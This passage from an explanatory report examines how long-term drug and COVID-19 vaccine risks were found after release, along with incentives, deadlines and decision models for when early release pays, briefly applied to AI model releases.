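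Doctors and vaccine recipients had sent the reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database that relies on people to notice a problem and report it. By April 21, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases among 7.98 million doses, and three of the patients had died, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Symptoms had begun 6 to 15 days after vaccination. The two-month rule could not have helped catch the disorder, because any volunteers who developed it would have done so in the first few weeks. The disorder was missed because the trial had too few people for it to show up.

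CDC's outside advisers voted 10 to 4 on April 23 to resume vaccination, and FDA added a warning. CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospitalizations and 6 deaths in a month, and cause 7 cases of the clotting disorder. In women aged 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 2,454 hospitalizations and 394 deaths, and cause one case. The balance was close for the younger women, and the four advisers who voted no wanted a stronger warning for this group. The estimates compared the vaccine with no vaccine, not with the mRNA vaccines, which had shown no such problem but were still in limited supply.

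The early cases gave a misleading picture of who was at risk. In April, 13 of the 15 patients were women under 50. By the end of August, Oliver and colleagues counted 54 cases among 14.1 million doses, and only 26 were in that group. Fifteen of the 54 patients had received the vaccine after the pause, and three of them died. In December, when mRNA vaccines were plentiful, the advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend them over Janssen's. According to FDA's *COVID-19 Vaccines*, the agency restricted the Janssen vaccine in May 2022 to adults who could not or would not take another one, and revoked its authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

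The pause also had a downside. In surveys cited by MacNeil and colleagues, the share of Americans willing to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within days. Health departments had been using it for people who were hard to reach for a second dose, such as those who were homeless or could not leave home.

### Heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines

Myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) took longer to link to a vaccine than the clotting disorder did, although it was more common in young men. Israel, which had vaccinated its population early, reported cases in the spring of 2021, and VAERS was receiving reports of cases in young American men. By the time CDC's advisers reviewed the evidence in June, Americans had received nearly 300 million doses of the mRNA vaccines. Among males aged 12 to 29, there had been about 41 reports of myocarditis per million second doses.

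One reason for the delay is that the states had offered vaccines to older people first, so few young men had received a second dose before the spring. Another is that ordinary viral infections also cause myocarditis. A few cases after vaccination look like the cases that doctors see every year, and researchers have to show that there are more of them than usual. That takes many more reports than a disorder that almost never occurs otherwise. (All these rates count reports, so they miss any case that nobody reported.)

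FDA added a warning in June 2021, and CDC kept recommending the vaccines. The later figures in Oliver and colleagues support that decision for adults. Over six months, vaccinating a million men aged 18 to 49 would prevent about 3,050 hospitalizations for COVID-19 and cause 13 cases of myocarditis. But a man of 18 has a higher risk of myocarditis than a man of 49 and a much lower risk from COVID-19, so the balance was less favorable for the youngest men than for the group as a whole. The myocarditis was usually mild. Of 47 patients aged 12 to 29 whose doctors followed up at least three months later, 91% had fully or probably recovered.

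### Effects that took time

Pfizer's trial had enough volunteers to reveal fading protection, but in December 2020 nobody had been vaccinated for long enough. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that no data beyond two months existed at authorization. As the trial continued, efficacy fell from about 96% in the first two months after the second dose to about 84% after four months.

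Moderna's vaccine held up better over a similar period. *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* (El Sahly, Baden and colleagues, 2021) reported on volunteers followed for a median of 5.3 months. Efficacy was 93.2% against illness and 98.2% against severe disease, according to Physician's Weekly. Efficacy against infections without symptoms, one of the questions FDA had left open, was 63.0%. In September 2021, FDA authorized a booster dose of Pfizer's vaccine for older and higher-risk people at least six months after their second dose.

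FDA could have learned about fading protection before release only by waiting longer, because even a million vaccinated volunteers followed for two months would not have shown how well the vaccine protected people in the sixth month. Following twenty thousand for two years would have revealed the loss of protection but almost certainly missed the clotting disorder. The million-person trial would probably have detected the disorder, but FDA could not realistically have learned about it without releasing the vaccine, so it mattered how quickly someone would notice the disorder after release.

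### Whether to vaccinate the placebo group

Continued follow-up was most informative while the trials still had placebo groups. Pfizer and BioNTech said in December 2020 that they had an "ethical responsibility" to offer the vaccine to their 22,000 placebo volunteers once the FDA authorized it, according to the Associated Press's *US experts convene to decide whether to OK Pfizer vaccine* (2020). They proposed to do this gradually, starting with those at highest risk, so a 70-year-old would be offered the vaccine before a healthy 30-year-old.

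FDA did not consider authorization a reason to stop comparing vaccinated volunteers with those on placebo. Krause and Gruber warned that vaccinating everyone on placebo immediately could jeopardize full approval, and they wanted placebo groups to continue for as long as feasible. FDA could not enforce this, because any volunteer was free to leave the trial and get the vaccine elsewhere.

The volunteers on placebo had a real claim to the vaccine. At the infection rate already observed in the trial, keeping 22,000 people on placebo for another two months would have meant about 190 more cases of COVID-19, perhaps nine of them severe, and vaccination could have prevented nearly all of them. The volunteers had also taken a risk to produce evidence that everyone else was about to use. But the claim was weaker for a healthy 30-year-old, who would have had to wait months for a dose outside the trial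 and, until then, would have been no better off for leaving it.

Pfizer told FDA's advisers that the trial would still have enough statistical power if it lost 20% of its placebo-controlled follow-up. The advisers were more worried about which participants would leave the placebo group. If older people left first, those who remained would be younger and healthier than the vaccine group, and the vaccine would look less effective and less safe than it was.

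Dean Follmann, a statistician at the National Institutes of Health, had suggested a way to vaccinate everyone and keep the trial blinded. Volunteers who had received placebo would get the vaccine, those who had received the vaccine would get placebo, and nobody would know the order. Researchers could then compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late, and a higher infection rate in the early group would mean that protection was fading. The design cannot measure protection compared with no vaccination, or detect a late harm that eventually affects both groups equally. Pfizer objected that it would have to obtain everyone's consent again and schedule extra visits. The companies instead told volunteers what they had received and offered the vaccine to the placebo group. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that this ended any long-term blinded comparison.

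### Full licensure and later follow-up

FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, when about 12,000 vaccinated volunteers had reached the usual six months of safety follow-up. It licensed Moderna's for adults in January 2022. Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 6 months to 11 years was still under emergency authorization in August 2024, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2024). A year later, FDA ended the remaining emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines and limited the licensed ones to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk.

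Researchers were still finding side effects years after the vaccines were first released. In 2024, the FDA added seizures caused by fever to the list of reactions reported after Pfizer's vaccine, following studies of mRNA vaccines in young children. It has also required Pfizer to study myocarditis further, including cases too mild to cause symptoms.

Most later evidence on protection comes from comparing people who chose vaccination with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in health and caution. Moderna could make a fairer comparison in the summer of 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant was spreading. It had randomly assigned its trial volunteers to receive the vaccine or a placebo, and the placebo group had since been vaccinated, months after the others. During July and August, the early group had about 77 cases per 1,000 person-years and the late group about 49, or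 36% fewer. Both groups faced the same variant, so the gap is good evidence that protection fades with time. The comparison could not show how much protection was left, because nearly everyone in it had been vaccinated.

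## How deadlines, revenue and politics shorten observation

Researchers first observe the people who take a new drug or vaccine, and FDA then reviews the data. For Pfizer's vaccine, FDA asked for two months of follow-up and then spent three weeks on the application. A longer review might have found a mistake in the data, but it could not have shown that protection would fade, because nobody had observed that yet. Commercial pressure mostly shortens the time companies spend observing patients, while deadlines shorten FDA's review of what the companies found.

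### Patents that run during the trial

US patents last 20 years, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound, so testing uses up part of the patent's term. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) ask whether this steers companies away from drugs that take a long time to test. They compare two prostate cancer trials. One took 3 years and followed patients whose cancer had spread, with a median follow-up of about a year. The other took 18 years and followed patients with early cancer, with a median follow-up of 9 years. A company paid for the first trial and the National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

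In a simplified version of their model, a company values the right to sell a drug at:

V = p × π × (d^T + d^(T+1) + … + d^(L−1))

Here T is the number of years of testing, L is the year the patent ends, π is the yearly profit, and p is the chance that the drug succeeds. The term d is what a dollar received a year from now is worth to the company today.

Suppose a company values a dollar of profit next year at 90 cents today (d = 0.9) and files its patent as the trial begins. A successful drug that needs 3 years of testing has 17 years of protected sales, worth 6.1 times a year's profit today. One that needs 18 years of testing has only 2 years of protected sales. A 1984 law can extend the patent by up to 5 years, but 7 years of sales that start 18 years from now are worth only 0.8 times a year's profit today. If both drugs cost the same to develop, the slower one would have to earn almost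 eight times as much a year to be equally attractive. The gap is wider for impatient managers, because their d is lower.

Budish and colleagues tested this idea by matching cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. They used survival as a proxy for trial length, since showing that a drug extends life takes longer when patients already live a long time. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survived for five years, compared with just over 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long. Across all the groups, each 10-percentage-point rise in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

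Companies might have had other reasons to avoid early cancers, such as a lack of promising ideas. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukemias and lymphomas, which can combine long survival with short trials. The FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures as surrogates for these diseases, so a company doesn't have to wait for deaths. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, and blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in that group too.

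Even a funder with no interest in profit would prefer quick answers, so the researchers also compared public and private trials. Each 10-point rise in survival was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. The researchers could not separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers using these data. This matters for policy because starting the patent term at approval would fix only the patent problem.

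Budish and colleagues estimate that if other cancers had been as quick to study as blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. This is a strong argument for surrogates, but only for those that predict survival well. Blood counts closely track the course of leukemia, but tumor response in advanced lung cancer barely predicted a drug's effect on survival across trials, so companies could have run many more trials with that surrogate and extended few lives. The estimate also relies on a single comparison of blood cancers with all other cancers, and the two groups may differ in ways that the check on fast-killing cancers did not detect.

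### Earning revenue before the result

Accelerated approval reverses a company's financial incentive to finish its confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug can earn $200 million a year and its trial has a 60% chance of success. Without accelerated approval, the company earns nothing until the trial succeeds, so each year of delay costs it an average of 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million. With accelerated approval, the company is already selling the drug and a failed trial would end those sales, so each year of delay earns it an average of 0.4 × $200 million = $80 million.

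Conversion to traditional approval can also raise sales, for instance by persuading insurers to pay. In this example, sales would have to rise by two-thirds before the company lost money by delaying. If the chance of success were 90%, an 11% increase would be enough. A company that believes in its drug therefore has much more reason to hurry than one with doubts.

This fits the finding by Tibau and colleagues that weaker drugs tend to take longer to convert to regular approval. The median time to conversion in their study was 2.3 years for drugs that improved quality of life and 4.2 years for the others, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

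Small companies depend most on early revenue. A firm with $150 million that spends $60 million a year will run out in two and a half years. If its trial needs five years to measure survival, it must persuade investors to fund the second half with only the surrogate result to show them. Sales under accelerated approval can fill that gap. Kaltenboeck and colleagues write that the pathway began as a solution to a timing problem and now solves an economic one as well, because companies use it for treatments they might not otherwise develop. But the companies that most need the early revenue also have the most to lose from a failed trial, since a firm with one product may not survive it.

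### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, FDA could take as long as it wanted to review an application. That year Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for a promise of quicker decisions. FDA's goal became to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months and priority ones within six. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million FDA spent reviewing new drugs.

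That year Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to leave the market or receive a boxed warning later. In their original figures, this happened to 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in FDA's drug center, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said FDA's own records had missed many too. In his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, given in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the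 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but it comes from only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missed warnings matter a good deal. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which approvals were near a deadline, since 88 of 314 is far from the vast majority.

In a larger follow-up, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that FDA's decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals again had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed the question with what they considered cleaner data and more control variables. They found a link that was neither robust nor statistically significant. (Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written the agency's reply in 2008.)

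In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues, who were not part of that dispute, followed all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, which affected 71 of the drugs (32%). Only three were withdrawals. The table shows how often these events occurred in certain groups of drugs compared with other drugs, after adjustment for the other characteristics.

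| Type of drug or approval | Rate of safety events compared with other drugs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs | 3.78 times | 1.77 to 8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Biological products | 1.93 times | 1.06 to 3.52 |
| Approved near a deadline | 1.90 times | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 times | 0.24 to 0.87 |

The deadline result supports Carpenter's, though drugs approved from 2001 to 2005 appear in both studies. It doesn't show that haste caused the problems, because FDA can approve a drug with clean data early, while an application that troubles the reviewers tends to last until the deadline. The drugs that FDA reviewed fastest had the fewest safety events, which would be hard to explain if speed itself were the danger. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* that drugs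 with reviews of more than 400 days faced safety actions sooner than others, so the most worrying drugs probably got the longest reviews.

A better test would compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved just after it. Reviewers would have had almost the same time for both groups, but would have rushed only the first.

### What a longer review could not find

In Downing's study, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Two more months of review would not have revealed most of these harms, because the patients who would suffer them had not yet taken the drug. Most trials that FDA bases approvals on enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as The Hospitalist noted in covering the study. Short observation therefore explains most of the safety problems found later better than hurried review does.

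It is also a likely reason why drugs with accelerated approval had more than twice as many safety events. But these drugs go to sicker patients, and the confirmatory trials can reveal harms that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. The 69% is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label. More serious actions were rarer, with six drugs receiving new boxed warnings and two leaving the market for safety reasons.

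The FDA has become quicker to act on some harms. Among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, Doernberg and colleagues found a median wait of 3.1 years for those approved before March 2008, when stronger monitoring powers took effect, and 1.8 years for those approved afterward. But the total time to a first safety action did not differ significantly between the two periods after they adjusted for the kinds of drugs involved.

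### Patients and politicians

Since the AIDS epidemic, patient groups have pressed the FDA to accept earlier evidence, which is often reasonable for people with a fatal disease. Someone who expects to live for one year loses little by accepting an unknown risk that might appear in five, but the same risk matters much more to a patient with decades to live.

The people who stand to lose from a hasty approval are harder to organize. Parents of boys with Duchenne know which decision they are waiting for, but someone a drug will injure in three years has no reason to write to FDA today. Some groups argue for caution on behalf of patients in general. In the National Center for Health Research's *Coalition follow-up letter to FDA regarding FDA overruling their own scientists*, 16 organizations, including Breast Cancer Action and the National Women's Health Network, objected to the way agency leaders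 had set aside their reviewers' conclusions.

Politicians can press the agency directly, as the White House did over the vaccine guidance, but most of their influence is slower. Congress has to renew the user fees every five years, which gives companies and patient groups a chance to bargain over deadlines. Presidents choose the commissioner, who can change how fast FDA works without a new law.

### The national priority vouchers

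In 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, launched a pilot program that promised some companies a decision within one to two months. A company could get a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher if its product matched one of five national priorities. FDA then reviewed the application in parts as they arrived and met with the company more often, and a council from several disciplines took part in the review, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Unlike the vouchers Stealth planned to sell, each of these applied to a single product, and the company could not transfer it.

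The vouchers shortened review but not observation. A company still had to run its trials, and the most it could save was the eight or nine months between the new target and the usual ten-month deadline. The shorter timeline raised doubts about whether reviewers could do the work properly. Peter Stein, who used to run FDA's Office of New Drugs, called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS reported. The agency had also lost many staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In 2008, Carpenter and his co-authors had argued for the reverse, "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

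The way FDA chose voucher recipients caused as much trouble as the speed. Deciding what counts as a "national priority" is partly a political judgment, and *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts consistently questioned how the agency awarded the vouchers. Companies that might have benefited also had doubts, and RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* describes their requests for more openness about the pilot and how it would become permanent.

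The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot, while the health department said it was still going.

Nobody can yet tell whether the quick reviews missed anything. If safety problems take about two years to emerge, most would not have appeared yet. The number of products is also small. About 14% of the drugs approved after March 2008 had a safety action within five years, so if all 22 products reached the market, about three would be expected to have one. Even if six did, twice the usual rate, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve.

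FDA's other recent step, asking for one main trial by default, may matter more because it reduces the evidence itself. The share of new drugs backed by at least two main trials had already fallen from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017, according to RAPS.

### How many years of life speed has gained

Defenders of accelerated approval can point to a large benefit. Merck estimates that the program brought Keytruda to patients about three years earlier, close to the median of 3.1 years that FDA gives for cancer drugs in the program. To estimate the years of life gained, researchers estimate how many patients took each drug during that time and how much longer they lived than they would have on the older treatment.

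The best-known result, 263,000 life-years gained, comes from *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, by Ágnes Benedict and colleagues at the research firm Evidera. The paper discloses funding from the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues made a similar calculation for Medicare patients in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

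| | Benedict and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 69 cancer treatments, 2006–2022 | 90 cancer uses, approved 2012–2020 |
| Patients | About 911,000 in the United States | 178,708 on Medicare |
| Life-years gained | 263,000 | 76,164 |
| Range | 148,000 to 368,000 | 71,520 to 80,658 |
| Average gain per patient | 3.5 months | 5.1 months |

Trials often report only median survival, so Naci and colleagues assumed that patients die at a constant rate. Average survival is then the median divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times the median. If a drug raises the median from 10 months to 12, patients gain an average of 2.9 months, and 10,000 patients gain about 2,400 years in total.

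Both teams assumed that without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date on which FDA converted or withdrew the drug. That probably exaggerates the head start. A company that couldn't yet sell its drug would have hurried to finish the trial, and patients would have had more reason to join it. When Naci and colleagues limited the head start to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the extra cost to Medicare fell from about $263,000 to $179,000 per life-year. With a shorter head start, fewer patients are also treated early, so fewer years of life can be credited to the program.

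Other choices lower the estimates. Benedict's team included only drugs with survival data, and Naci's team counted no gain for drugs without it. BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) called the 263,000 figure "far from firm" but almost certainly too low. Neither estimate includes patients who felt better without living longer.

These results are compatible with the finding that fewer than half of the drugs in one group had been shown to extend survival or improve quality of life. In *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, Patterson, O'Brien and a colleague (2024) explain that one study counted drugs and the other counted years of life. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a policy group that drug companies fund, but they are right about this. If one widely used drug works very well and nine others do nothing, the program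 has saved many lives even though most of the drugs have failed.

The Medicare figures are similar. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the life-years gained, and two of those were for Keytruda in lung cancer. 48% of the patients took drugs for uses in which trials had found no survival benefit. The extra cost per life-year ranged from about $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer.

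So the large totals do not justify every early approval that went into them. FDA could have kept most of the benefit while approving far fewer drugs early, if it could have recognized the good ones in advance. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought this was partly possible. They expected drugs with a large effect on the surrogate to succeed, and were wary of drugs with a small effect and of companies that sought accelerated approval after failing to win ordinary approval.

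## When releasing on early evidence pays, and what a race changes

A regulator can work out how likely a drug must be to work before early release is worth the risk, even without being able to identify every good drug in advance. This threshold depends on how much good or harm the drug could do, how long it takes to prove whether it works, and how long it takes to withdraw it if it doesn't. The simple model below uses invented numbers for illustration only, and applies equally to drugs and AI models.

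### The release-or-wait inequality

Let p be the chance that the product works. If it works, its users gain B a year, and if it doesn't, they lose H a year. Confirming whether it works takes T years if the product is held back until then and T′ years if it is already in use. Removing a failed product takes another L years.

Early release gives people T more years of a working product, worth B·T. It also exposes them to a failed one for T′ + L years, which costs H(T′ + L). On average, early release beats waiting when p·B·T is greater than (1 − p)·H·(T′ + L), or:

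p/(1 − p) > H(T′ + L)/(B·T)

The table shows the result when the yearly benefit and harm are equal.

| Years to confirm if release waits (T) | Years to confirm after release (T′) | Years to remove a failure (L) | Early release pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 73% |

A regulator that removes failures in six months can reasonably release a product with a 55% chance of working, but one that takes two years should hold it back. After the main trial results came in, FDA took ten days to withdraw hydroxychloroquine and 33 months to withdraw Pepaxto. In this example, slow confirmation matters even more than slow removal. The last row is realistic for cancer drugs, since conversion to full approval took about twice as long when the confirmatory trial had not begun by the time of approval.

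The relative size of the benefit and harm can matter more than all of these delays. With two-year removal and T = T′ = 3, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 29% if the harm is one-quarter the size of the benefit, as it may be for a dying patient. It rises to 87% if the harm is four times the benefit, as it may be for a healthy person offered a vaccine.

Early release is also hard to justify when testing is quick. If T and T′ are both one year and removal takes two years, the threshold is 75%. COVID-19 antibody tests are an extreme case because a laboratory could check them in days.

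### Where the inequality fails

The model assumes that harm stops when the product is removed. Suppose instead that a failed product also does lasting damage equal to ten years of benefit. With T = T′ = 3, the threshold is 82% if removal takes six months and 83% if it takes two years. Quick removal hardly helps, because most of the damage is done before the product is removed. Gene therapies such as Elevidys are close to this case, since doctors cannot remove the treatment once they have given it.

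Undoing a release can also be expensive in itself. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, and find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reconsider its approval.

The model also assumes that waiting produces an answer. If people can learn about a product only by using it, T has no limit, and the inequality favors release however small p is, as long as removal works and the harm is reversible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes two earlier economic models of AI that differ on this point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the risk of disaster becomes clearer over time, which is a reason to delay. Gans assumes that people learn about the social costs by adopting AI, which can justify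 spreading it faster if adoption is reversible. The COVID-19 vaccines had problems of both kinds, since it took time for fading protection to appear and wide use to reveal the clotting disorder.

Regulators rarely know p, but this uncertainty is not a problem by itself. If p is equally likely to be 50% or 80%, a regulator can use the average, 65%, because the expected gain rises linearly with p. A bigger problem is that estimates based on promising early results are usually too high.

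### Why early results look too good

Trial results depend partly on luck, and researchers stop a trial early for benefit only if the results look unusually good. Suppose a drug extends life by 2 months, and halfway through the trial the estimate has a standard error of 2 months. A common rule lets researchers stop at that point if the estimate is at least 5.6 months, or about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Researchers would stop about 4% of such trials, and the average estimated gain in those trials would be 6.4 months, more than three times the true figure, even if everyone had followed the rules.

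*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured how much stopping early exaggerates benefit in real trials. It compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not and that addressed the same 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, those that stopped early would typically show 43%, and they would show a 29% reduction for a treatment with no effect. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when combined.

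The exaggeration was large mainly in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to its size after adjusting for the number of events.

Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010) that Bassler's team had in effect sorted the trials by their results. Trials with very good results stop early, so the remaining trials will look worse than average even if nothing is wrong with any of them. The team replied by comparing the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85. At that ratio, a true 20% reduction would look like 32%. The first comparison probably overstates the problem, but the second probably understates it because published successes can discourage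 further trials.

Researchers can avoid this dispute by using a simulation, where they know the true effect. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs for preventing events such as strokes, and assumed that half the drugs had no effect. In the typical trial that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was roughly two-thirds of the observed one. Trials that stopped early overstated the reduction by a median of 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the same kind of trial run to completion. Researchers needed about 250 events to keep the error below 5 points. But fewer than 1% of the trials that stopped early were of drugs that did harm, so an early result was a much better guide to whether a drug helped than to how much it helped.

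This affects the inequality through B. If the true benefit is two-thirds of the estimate, the threshold with three-year confirmation and two-year removal rises from 62.5% to 71%. Short trials also miss late harms, so the estimate of H is likely to be too low, which would also make the calculated threshold too low.

Stopping a trial early can still be right. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming argued that if a treatment clearly saves lives, researchers should not keep giving some patients a worse one just to measure the benefit more precisely. They recommended using existing statistical methods to adjust the estimated benefit downward. In one trial for cancer of the esophagus, 30% of patients who received radiotherapy and chemotherapy were alive after three years, compared with none of those who received chemotherapy alone. The decision to stop that trial would have been the same even if the estimated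 benefit was somewhat exaggerated.

Unplanned checks are harder to defend. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which explains the standard guideline for reporting trials, warns that researchers who look at the data without a statistical plan, after very few events, may see results that are extreme by chance. Testing a useless drug five times during a trial at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one significant result.

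The opposite error occurs when researchers stop a trial because it looks hopeless. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* notes that such trials can substantially understate a treatment's effect. Biogen stopped EMERGE, a trial of aducanumab, for futility, but the final data favored the drug.

### How strict an approval standard should be

The FDA usually allows a drug that does nothing a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, regardless of the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* what the limit should be if regulators weighed each kind of mistake by the harm it does to patients.

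Let A be the cost per patient of approving a useless drug with side effects, and R the cost per patient of rejecting one that works. A trial has n patients in each group, and N people have the disease. If the drug is equally likely to work or not before the trial, the expected cost is:

½·A·(N·α + n) + ½·R·N·(β + γn)

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting a working one. The n in the first bracket represents trial participants who take a useless drug, and γn represents the harm of delaying a working drug while the company enrolls more people. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size and passing score that minimized the total.

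They set R equal to each disease's severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, using US data on deaths and disability. They set A at 0.07 for every drug, based on the harm caused by medical treatment in general. Whatever the trial's size, the rule that minimizes expected harm is to approve a drug when p/(1 − p) exceeds A/R, where p is the probability that the drug works, given the trial's results. The last column of the table applies this rule to their figures.

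| Disease | Severity (R) | Best false-positive rate | Patients per group | Approve if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 | 28% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

On these figures, FDA is far too strict about pancreatic cancer and too lenient about prostate cancer. The general idea is sound, because rejecting a working drug does more harm to patients who have a deadly disease and no good treatment. But the figures set that harm at the full severity of the disease, as though any working drug would cure it, while the trials are designed to detect an effect of only one-eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, regulators should approve it only if it had at least about a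 50% chance of working, rather than 9%. In a trial of the same size, the best false-positive rate would fall from 27.9% to about 8%.

The 50:50 starting assumption matters too, since a regulator should demand stronger evidence for a treatment that is unlikely to work. Bayesian methods combine trial data with earlier evidence in this way. FDA issued guidance on using them for medical devices in 2010 but held off on doing the same for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). FDA has now published draft guidance for drugs as well. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticizes the draft because its first proposed approach to trial design is still to match the conventional false-positive rate.

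A company pays for its drug's trials and can abandon them, but Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the regulator as if it ran them. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that gathers evidence bit by bit and earns the same from approval whether or not the drug works. The company keeps testing until the estimated chance that the drug works rises to the regulator's standard or falls so low that further research isn't worth the money.

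If testing cost nothing and took no time, a strict standard would have no drawback. Suppose 30 of 100 drugs work. A regulator that approved each drug as soon as it reached a 60% chance of working would approve 50, including all 30 that work. With a 90% standard, it would approve only about 33, still including those 30. But testing is expensive, and a higher standard makes companies abandon more drugs, some of which would have worked. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would choose case by case, because companies then do more research. If research is costly enough, society can even do better by letting the company decide when to stop testing and ask for approval, although more bad drugs would be approved.

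*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds the possibility of withdrawing a product after release. The ideal regulator then needs one level of confidence for abandoning a product before release, another for releasing it, and a third for withdrawing it if bad news accumulates. A company that faces no regulation or liability and earns the same from good and bad products would release a product at once and never withdraw it.

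In this model, the regulator should be more lenient when a good product would be worth much more to society than it earns the company. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Henry and colleagues say they think this justified approving COVID-19 vaccines earlier, moving quickly to learning from use, and providing protection from lawsuits. The argument depends on close monitoring after release, which they acknowledge is difficult even for drugs.

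### How long a developer should watch a new model

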